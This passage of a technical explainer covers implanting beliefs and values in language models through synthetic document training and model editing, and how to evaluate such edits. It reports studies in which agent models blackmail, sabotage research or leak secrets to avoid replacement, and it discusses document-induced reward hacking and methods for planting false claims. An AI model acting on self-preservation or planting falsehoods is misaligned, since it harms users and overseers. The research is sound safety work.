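4. Software puts a short marker in front of every synthetic document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. The model trains on the mixture with the same objective as in its original training, usually through a LoRA adapter.

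The description in the first step partly addresses the objection by Hase and colleagues that a changed fact doesn't determine its own consequences. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a false law under which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Somebody still has to decide whether a year on Earth would then have a different length or something would keep it the same, but the description has room for that decision, unlike a triple.

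Variety in the second step matters a good deal. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were just paraphrases of the description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim about as well as the others, but did much worse on tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, an agent trained that way might correctly answer "Lisbon" when asked, but still book calls on Chicago time.

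Other choices mattered less. One round of rewriting strengthened the implanted belief, but a second round made no difference or slightly weakened it. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less trustworthy had little effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, and plain explanatory text did worse than realistic documents with the same number of tokens.

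The claim usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though claims that contradict basic knowledge needed more. The full set of 40,000 documents, at about 500 tokens each, comes to 20 million tokens. Generating it cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At $80 each, separate sets for a thousand ministers would cost $80,000 before any training. One set can probably cover many related facts, and Slocum and colleagues put 40 claims into a single small model, but the method still suits only a few important claims. It implants them more deeply than prompts or AlphaEdit do, and most of the implanted claims survived challenges that defeated those two methods.

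Customers of closed models usually can't train them on plain documents. To implant claims in GPT-4.1, the researchers instead trained it on generated conversations in which the assistant stated the claim, and this worked very well. On an open model, conversations worked as well as documents only when the training covered both the user's words and the assistant's, whereas standard chat training covers only the assistant's.

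### What the marker does

Without the marker and the web pages, a model tends to bring up the new claim where it doesn't belong. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. When they asked the model for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned Relyvrio.

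This happens because the training data is so lopsided. If every synthetic document is about Northgate, the model can reduce its prediction error by expecting Northgate everywhere. The chance that it writes about the Lisbon office is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{Northgate comes up}) \times P(\text{Lisbon} \mid \text{Northgate comes up})$$

An operator wants to raise the second and leave the first alone. The marker helps to separate them. If it takes up the first $m$ tokens of a document with $n$ tokens, the training minimises

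$$-\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The sum starts after the marker, so the model learns to predict the document when the marker comes first but doesn't learn to write the marker itself. Because web pages have no marker, the model can learn to predict Northgate after the marker and keep its usual predictions elsewhere.

The models gave the implanted answer in ordinary chats without the marker, even though the claim never appeared without it in training. A direct question about Northgate may have the same effect as the marker because it raises the topic. Both precautions helped, since leaving out the web pages led to more unwanted mentions and training on the marker's own tokens weakened the belief. Slocum and colleagues found that even with both precautions, the models mentioned the topic somewhat more often than before.

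Some safety testers implant a claim to see how a model acts on it, so the claim is useless to them if the model rarely brings it up. One such team left out the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, to make the model use the claim in tasks where nobody had asked about it.

| Setting | Slocum and colleagues | The safety testers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 40,000 | About 9,600 |
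| Average length | About 500 tokens | About 2,100 tokens |
| Total synthetic text | About 20 million tokens | About 20.5 million tokens |
| Ordinary web pages | 40,000 | None in some experiments |
| Marker | Yes | No |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 32 |
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |

With the total amount of text almost the same, the testers often got the best results by training three times on a third as many documents, although this reduced variety. Slocum and colleagues also found that repeating a smaller set was fine for plausible claims. But for one claim that contradicted basic knowledge, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

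The two teams used different models and claims, so the table can't show which recipe is better. For Northgate, I would be cautious about copying the testers' settings, because they could make the agent mention Lisbon in every email, which would be a nuisance. The operator could start with the marker and drop it only if the agent keeps booking calls at the wrong time.

### Faults in practice

Language models repeat themselves when they write thousands of documents. The testers found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic text. Anthropic apparently had the same problem. The instructions for generating documents in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) ban the names Sarah, Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez and Emily. The testers also supplied randomly generated names and a list of things to avoid.

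Some patterns in training documents are harder to spot than a repeated name. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web pages do. When they asked a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often answered with the implanted claim.

A second fault is that the model can recall knowledge but doesn't use it. The testers repeatedly found that the model answered direct questions correctly but didn't change its behaviour in a task. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For an agent that rewrites TypeScript code, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, while a document about the error handling they require in TypeScript services could work. Placing the test's own prompts in front of the documents raised recall most, but it made some models write like web pages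 instead of answering, and the team largely stopped using it. These fixes also make test results less informative, because if the documents describe the test situation, success there is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

The third problem is that a model trained on synthetic documents may answer properly and then continue into random text. This affected 2% to 10% of answers from GPT-OSS 120B and almost none from Kimi K2.5. Synthetic documents lack chat formatting, including the token that ends an answer, but adding that token to them wasn't enough to fix the problem. In an agent, other software may treat the extra text as a command.

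Researchers at Google DeepMind had similar trouble when they tried to give Gemini 3 Flash better traits. They spent weeks on document training without a positive result, and often saw severe losses of ability. They suspect that starting from a model without chat training helped, because there were no chat skills to erase. This is an argument for midtraining, which puts the documents between the original training and the chat training, but an operator who has only the finished model can't do that.

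Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that models can learn claims imperfectly when documents contain negations, citing the paper *Negation Neglect*. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could identify the documents as false when asked.

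So a document stating that Northgate did *not* move to Porto might make the model more inclined to place it there, and it is safer to write that the office is in Lisbon. The same caution should apply to prohibitions. "The agent holds refunds above $500 until a manager approves them" describes the wanted action, so it should be safer than "the agent never pays refunds above $500", which repeats the unwanted one. Kutasov and colleagues similarly forbid examples in which Claude misbehaves, because the model might learn that this is how it behaves.

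### Describing a model to itself

A value can be written as a factual claim about the model, such as "This assistant tells customers about faults in the vans it sells", which documents can repeat, explain and illustrate like any other claim. Training a model on documents about its behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, but did not demonstrate it. Training on them made the behaviour more or less common, depending on their content.

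Anthropic now does this on a large scale. It publishes a "constitution", a long statement of the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that was not in its prompt, and that Anthropic confirmed the text had been part of training. The published constitution has over 35,000 tokens. Including it in the prompt would add 17.5 cents to each call at the uncached price of $5 per million tokens used in the earlier cost example.

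### The same cheese, two different values

People usually train values into a model with examples of good behaviour, but any set of examples fits more than one value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that documents can determine which one the model learns. (A model spec, like a constitution, is a developer's description of how its model should behave.)

In their example, the researchers wrote chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same chats.

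The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese chats covered none of these subjects. Training on the documents without the chats had a weaker effect, so the chats also contributed.

A more serious test used scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent, reads in the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgement. They trained two models on documents about the spec and then on ordinary single-question conversations that followed it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent acted harmfully.

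| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

This experiment showed a change in the actions an agent took with its tools, whereas Behavior Editing used question-and-answer tests. On Qwen3, though, training on conversations with reasoning achieved most of the improvement without the documents, and with up to 80,000 conversations it matched training that included them. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, so Qwen3 reached the same result with about ten times fewer conversations with reasoning.

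The spec also addressed the same temptation that the tests posed. The result shows that a value can carry over from conversation to action, but not that a spec about self-preservation would make an agent honest about expenses.

Only the cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* was midtraining in the strict sense. One of the researchers explained in the comments that the agent tests used models which already had their chat training, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help finished models. This is good news for operators, most of whom have finished models.

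### Rules with reasons

A developer writing a spec has to decide how much to explain. A bare rule is short and easy to check, but including the reason may help the model in cases the rule's author didn't foresee. One such case is the $900 refund requested as two payments of $450, which the refund rule left open. If the model knows the rule exists to limit what one dishonest customer can take, it can tell that a manager has to approve the refund.

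Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third broke each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers generated the same amount of training text from each spec. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions compared with the rules alone.

The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. A refund agent might similarly decide that a rule about serving customers promptly requires it to skip the manager. The table shows how often the models reasoned this way, in per cent.

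| Spec | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

On Qwen2.5, reasons worked much better than subrules. On Qwen3, bare rules led to so little misuse that there was hardly anything left to improve. Tests of five rules on two models from one family can't show whether reasons are better in general, and a refund limit that never varies may not need its reasons explained. But nothing in these results suggests that reasons do harm, and they take little effort to write.

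Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern with conversations instead of documents. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, three kinds of scenario where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant had behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

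Transcripts so similar to the test could have taught the model to recognise it, so the researchers tried conversations less like it, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts. The most important step in making them was the last, when Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

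### Training on a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues traced the original misbehaviour to gaps in training. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on behaving like the AIs depicted in its original training data, many of which came from science fiction. In support of this explanation, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

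Training on documents can change those expectations. The team generated stories about AIs that follow the constitution, none of which mentioned blackmail, and documents that discuss the constitution directly. For the documents about the constitution, Claude listed about a hundred document types and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype, rewrote them and scored them for consistency with the constitution. To keep the collection varied, some documents were deliberately critical of the constitution or neutral about it. Claude was told not to include dates, links or real experts, because training on invented details about the world would give the model false beliefs.

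After training on a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The model's only chat training was general and did not target this behaviour. Instilling a character seems to take more text than instilling a single claim. More text helped steadily up to about 350 million tokens, over 15 times what Slocum and colleagues used for one claim.

A blackmail rate of 19 per cent is still high. Anthropic combines the documents with demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and has used these methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The effect of the documents survived a round of reinforcement learning, but that round also trained the model to be harmless, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents.

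The trained models answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *you* think. They had learned the constitution partly as information about a character called Claude, rather than wholly as their own values, and the gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. A company would be sensible to ask its own agent both questions.

### "What is 1+1?"

The Google DeepMind researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. They generated chats in which the assistant did this, and each chat looked reasonable. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

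Nothing in the training chats taught the model to do otherwise. If every request in the data is unclear, "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" predict the answers equally well, and the second is simpler to learn. Google DeepMind describes the general problem as a model learning "always Y" from too many examples of the form "if X, then Y". For the same reason, the practice cases for a refund limit should include amounts both above and below it.

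Because no one can find this fault by reading the examples one at a time, the team had a language model read batches of training chats and list recurring patterns. They then merged the patterns that turned up more than once and counted them in a larger sample. They found, for instance, that too many answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and suspected this was why the model agreed too easily with people suffering from delusions. Removing those examples cut such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's answers but left its handling of delusions unchanged, so the suspicion was probably wrong.

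Training on chats improved behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests. Training on documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the chats. The models could list the desired traits well before they showed them in conversation, so they were again recalling what they had learned without using it. The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This casts doubt on one apparent success, because a model that can no longer send a threatening email gets the same test result as one that refuses to.

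### Why OpenAI found so little

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is the main negative result. OpenAI started with three copies of a model similar to its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a choice and behave well, and another on documents in which the AIs behave badly. The third skipped this stage. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that such documents change how models behave. OpenAI then trained all three copies on reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

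On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the earlier work. On more realistic chats, documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs had similar effects, and both copies trained on them did as well as the third or better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable. On one benchmark, the documents about misbehaving AIs produced better behaviour than those about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that the documents may have drawn attention to alignment regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

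This is hard to reconcile with a fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, but the experiments differ in several ways. OpenAI's documents are about fictional AIs in set scenarios, while Anthropic's describe Claude and its constitution. OpenAI also didn't follow the documents with demonstrations of good behaviour, and Li and colleagues had found that documents alone worked far less well than documents and demonstrations together. The later training was on mathematics and code, which did not reinforce what the models had learned about good conduct. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's documents did make a clear difference, and the documents about well-behaved AIs worked better there.

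I think the lack of demonstrations is the most plausible explanation, though no experiment has isolated it. Other researchers should follow OpenAI in also training a copy of the model on the opposite documents. Kutasov and colleagues compared their story-trained model with one that had skipped the stories, so they couldn't tell whether an effect came from what the stories said or just from their being about AI. The cheese experiment can separate the effect of what the documents said from the effect of their topic, because both models read about cheese.

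Baines and colleagues found that later training could override the motive that the documents had installed, even when 2% of the later examples favoured a competing one.

### Is this editing?

Document training is editing in the sense that it targets one chosen claim or value. However, it uses ordinary fine-tuning, with the usual optimiser and objective, and changes the weights broadly.

The size of the change partly shows how this training differs from a direct edit such as ROME. A rank-64 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix in Llama 3.3 70B has about 830 million trainable numbers, while a ROME edit to one MLP matrix in the same model takes about 37,000. Slocum and colleagues got good results from a rank-1 adapter, but only after ten passes through the documents instead of one. Even then, the adapter's values were learned in training rather than calculated for a particular fact.

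The training also changes the model's hidden states on unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 pieces of ordinary web text before and after training it on synthetic documents alone. The average difference between its hidden states pointed to the implanted topic. When they added more of that difference to the hidden states, the model began to write text like its training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces across 33 narrowly trained models, 20 of them made with SDF.

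ROME and AlphaEdit protect a model's other knowledge through a term in a formula. Document training has to get this locality from the rest of the training text: the web pages, the marker and the ordinary chats.

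## Testing whether an edit has worked

An edit can score almost perfectly on the usual tests and still fail when somebody uses the model. This is partly because the tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the preceding tokens of the correct answer each time it predicts the next one.

### Why the usual scores are too high

For teacher forcing, the software places the correct answer after the question and runs the model over the whole text once. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model then predicts every token of the answer in a single pass, and no prediction depends on the model's earlier ones. If $x$ is the question and the correct answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is the share of tokens that the model ranks first:

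$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{t} P(t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) = y_j\Big\}$$

Suppose an edit to make Claudia Sheinbaum Mexico's president has failed, so the model would still begin its answer with "Andrés". The test marks that token wrong but then supplies "Claudia", and a model that has read about Mexican politics may well predict "Sheinbaum" next. The failed edit then scores 50%, counting each name as one token. In a real letter, the same model would continue from "Andrés" to "Manuel López Obrador".

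Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such testing habits matter. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, kept those a model answered wrongly, and edited each right answer into a fresh copy of the model. They scored every edit with the usual test and with a more realistic one, which put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer.

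On the new questions, average reliability across six editing methods and three models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. It also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main cause. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on the new questions, in per cent.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 |
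| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 |

GRACE ranks near the top in the usual test but last in the realistic one, so the usual test is unreliable even for ranking methods.

Teacher forcing was not the largest cause of this, although it gets most of the blame. When Yang and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else, ROME's score fell only from 98.5% to 96.7%, and fine-tuning stayed at 100%. The models in these tests always chose the most probable token, so a model that gets every token right under teacher forcing will write the same answer without it. Teacher forcing therefore raises scores only by giving partial credit to answers that are partly wrong. This mostly helps weak editors such as WISE, whose score fell from 90.8% to 76.5% without it.

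Cutting off the models' output inflated scores more. The usual test ignores everything beyond the length of the correct answer. When the models could continue until they stopped on their own, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and fine-tuning's from 100% to 20.2%. One model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on 1 April, then added that 1 April ends at noon on 2 April. Putting an instruction before the question reduced the drop in scores but did not eliminate it. Two of the three models seem to have had no chat training, which could explain some of the rambling, but the chat version of Llama 2 did about as badly as the others.

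After 1,000 edits made one at a time, reliability in the realistic test averaged 9.3%. The paper reports this as the average without fine-tuning, but its table shows that fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5%, is included. The other methods averaged about 3%. They are all older, and the test included none of the sturdier sequential editors. Jung and colleagues have since made free writing one of their main measures, and other studies should too.

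### Has the model learned a fact or a word?

An edited model that writes the new answer freely and then stops may still have learned only to produce that word after a certain name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested nine direct editors for this, with 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The researchers then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where any language except English would be correct. In a separate test, they asked the model whether the statement that her mother tongue is English was true or false.

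The table shows AlphaEdit's results on Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Judged the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |

Edits that added a negative statement failed in the same way. On CounterFact, after edits of the form "is *not* English", the model completed the positive sentence with "English" 83.0% of the time.

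The paper compares editing to an adversarial attack, such as adding faint noise to a picture of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. In both cases, a program searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the objective doesn't require the change to make sense. For example, the editing objective doesn't reward leaving "English" out where it doesn't belong.

Another reason is that AlphaEdit, like ROME, takes its key from the last token of the subject. A language model processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the key is identical in both sentences. Only the later layers can distinguish the sentences, and the edit pushes them strongly towards "English" either way.

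The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On WikiCounterFact, the edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer after "is not" in 4% to 8% of cases, although fewer of the edits had worked in the first place. The methods' developers do not seem to have published a reply, but they could fairly object that the negation test has no baseline from the unedited model. Language models often handle "not" badly. If the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the edited model is treating the new fact much as the unedited model treated the old one.

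The true-or-false results are harder to dismiss, because those statements contain no negation. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B completed 86.0% of the CounterFact sentences with the new answer but judged only 31.2% of the same facts true. However, the correct verdict was always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would also pass. A better test would include false statements.

### Twenty-four false facts

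Slocum and colleagues tested belief depth by implanting false claims, because a model that accepts a false claim cannot have known it beforehand. They chose 24 claims at four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Claims | Example | What the claim has to overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony fly faster than 80 mph | Basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
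| Before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |

The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B by prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they split each story into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they used their full procedure. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

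Three tests measured how far a claim affected the model's answers on related topics. They used downstream tasks, questions about causal implications, and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from assumed quantities). For the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, the downstream task might be to write code for a smart oven. The causal question might be about safety rules in a commercial bakery, with no mention of baking temperatures. The Fermi estimate might be of the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.

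The researchers also tested whether the model would keep believing the claims when challenged. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim. Finally, they had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. The paper shows most of the rates only in charts, so the table describes them in words.

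| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Used most claims, but few egregious ones | Rarely used the claim | Used most claims, but few egregious ones |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Often used the claim | Rarely used the claim | Often used the claim |
| Warning about false training | Often gave the claim up | Did poorly | Mostly kept the claim |
| Finding errors in a passage | Often rejected the claim | Did poorly | Mostly missed the error, except with the least plausible claims |
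| Debate | Often gave way | Did poorly | Mostly kept the claim |

One Fermi estimate shows how differently the methods affect answers to related questions. The implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery dated to 2018. The question was how much tuition American universities in the north-east earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million a year. The prompted model mentioned the discovery but estimated $23 million, about the same as the AlphaEdit model, which didn't mention it.

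### Why prompts spread but give way

A prompt stays in the model's context throughout its answer. Attention can draw on it at any step, whether the model is writing code or estimating a budget, so a claim in the prompt can affect tasks that nobody planned for. But the weights still hold the old fact, and the model can revert to it when a question casts doubt on the prompt.

The published conversations about Kansas are an example of this. Voters there rejected the amendment. After the warning about false training, the prompted model corrected the claim in its prompt that the amendment had passed. The SDF model repeated that claim and added that this was "according to verified information".

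Slocum and colleagues also tried telling an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when the instructions called for scrutiny. In scenarios where the false answer would hurt somebody, it also dropped that answer more readily than the SDF model did, at least for the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff. SDF models are evidently doing something other than pretending.

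### Why AlphaEdit did poorly

AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short object, and most of these claims had neither. One claim was "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin". If the researchers shortened it to "The amendment passed", the model could not connect it with the other edits about Kansas. If they kept the details, the key no longer represented only the subject, because the vector at the subject's last token also carries information from all the words before it. Trying many versions of each sentence brought no consistent improvement.

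This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for triples. It is better suited to a change of president than to the story of a referendum. But some of the claims did involve only a single quantity, such as the oven temperature.

### Where document training fails

SDF was weakest on the egregious claims. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model also did badly on egregious claims when it had to choose between full true and false accounts shown side by side.

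An operator can partly predict how well an edit will work before making it. Slocum and colleagues asked the unedited model to choose between the true and false answers and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility was a less accurate way to predict the results.

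More reasoning did not weaken the claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through in at most 10% of cases. This is weak evidence about current agents, which can work for hours and reason for much longer.

The debate result also calls for some caution. In the published debate with the SDF model about Kansas, Claude never states that voters rejected the amendment. It argues that a 52% to 48% margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. This is a bad argument, and the SDF model was right not to be persuaded by it.

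Evidence changed the SDF model's belief much more than argument did. When a web search in an agent setting returned the true account, the model's belief in the false claim fell sharply. A search that returned the false account shifted the unedited model's belief to a similar degree, so the effect was not specific to implanted claims. The same text had less effect when it came from a user, and the least effect in the system prompt.

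This is the study's most important result for agents, because editing the weights does not determine which documents an agent will rely on. Northgate's agent might hold firm when a customer insists that the office is in Chicago, then find an old business directory and book the call on Chicago time.

### Looking inside the model

A model could learn to talk as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

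$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the formula separates ordinary true statements from ordinary false ones. On most claims, apart from the egregious ones, the trained probe classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. This held for both prompting and SDF.

The prompted models gave up many of those claims under pressure, so a reading of "true" from this probe does not show that a claim is deeply held. The researchers therefore made the probe stricter. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects they had not edited, and looked for a single direction that separated true from false across all 60. They trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject.

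The strict probe caught most of the false claims. It missed the claims SDF had implanted about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe partly relied on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a statement seems, and synthetic documents often present their claims as surprising.

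### Believing whatever is in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every new set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and trained the model on them, with the matching claim in tags before each document. They then put a new claim in the tags and used the model as an ordinary chat model.

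An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the tags or the prompt. On simple questions about unseen claims, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the improvement came from the first 100 claims, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1.

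The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which makes the test easier. For false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had mostly learned to follow the tags. It acted on about 90% of claims, but no more than 20% of the time without mentioning the prompt.

Belief was also weaker when the user challenged it. In one test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. After both objections, the original model still held the claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model still held it in 47%. Models trained with SDF on one particular claim kept it more often.

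### When the test becomes the training target

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the prompt. Belief rates rose, matching those of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the training rewarded almost the same behavior that the researchers counted as belief, so the higher rates are weaker evidence than they seem.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose a model that believes a claim never mentions the prompt, while a model that is only playing along mentions it 90% of the time. An answer that doesn't mention the prompt is then strong evidence of belief:

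$$\frac{P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{playing along})} = \frac{1}{0.1} = 10$$

If we then train both models not to mention the prompt, until the second mentions it only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the same answer gives almost no evidence of which model wrote it. In one early run, the model reached a perfect belief rate by cutting its written reasoning to almost nothing, which left it little room to mention the prompt.

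The rate rose only from 47% to 55% on the push-back test, which was not part of the reward. The extra training made the model slightly worse on questions that assumed the true fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a measure that the training had not targeted. Their "Jacobian lens" translates hidden states from the middle layers into likely words, and they counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "wrong". Just after a false claim in the tags, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, while the trained model averaged 0.013, about the same as for a true claim.

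This looks like belief, but the model may instead have become less alert to falsehood in general. Training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the prompt, from 1.74 to a little over 0.3. Before the reinforcement learning, a claim's count was also unrelated to how well the claim survived push-back.

An operator can make the same mistake without reinforcement learning, by rewriting the training documents each time the agent fails a question. The final test needs questions that the operator did not use to guide those revisions.

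### Damage elsewhere

After training, Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on MMLU, GSM8K or GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A test of the model's sense of reality did find damage. They asked whether a named thing was real or fictional and calculated

$$p = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}.$$

They then subtracted the average for fictional things from the average for real ones, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows the results for names the researchers made up, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River.

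| Model | Average $p$, real things | Average $p$, invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe claims in tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on documents about a single false claim made the model far more likely to treat other invented things as real. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, so a tester who used Hogwarts alone would have missed most of the damage. The study doesn't mention also training these SDF models on ordinary web pages, which might have reduced the damage. It also doesn't show whether documents about a *true* change, such as Northgate's move, have the same effect.

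An edit can also change answers that have nothing to do with it. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with questions closely related to the implanted claim, questions distantly related to it, and unrelated questions containing words that might prompt the model to bring it up. For Northgate, these could be a question about another freight company, a request for career advice in logistics, and a request for a poem about moving house. The answers should be as good as the original model's and mention Lisbon no more often.

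### A test for an edited agent

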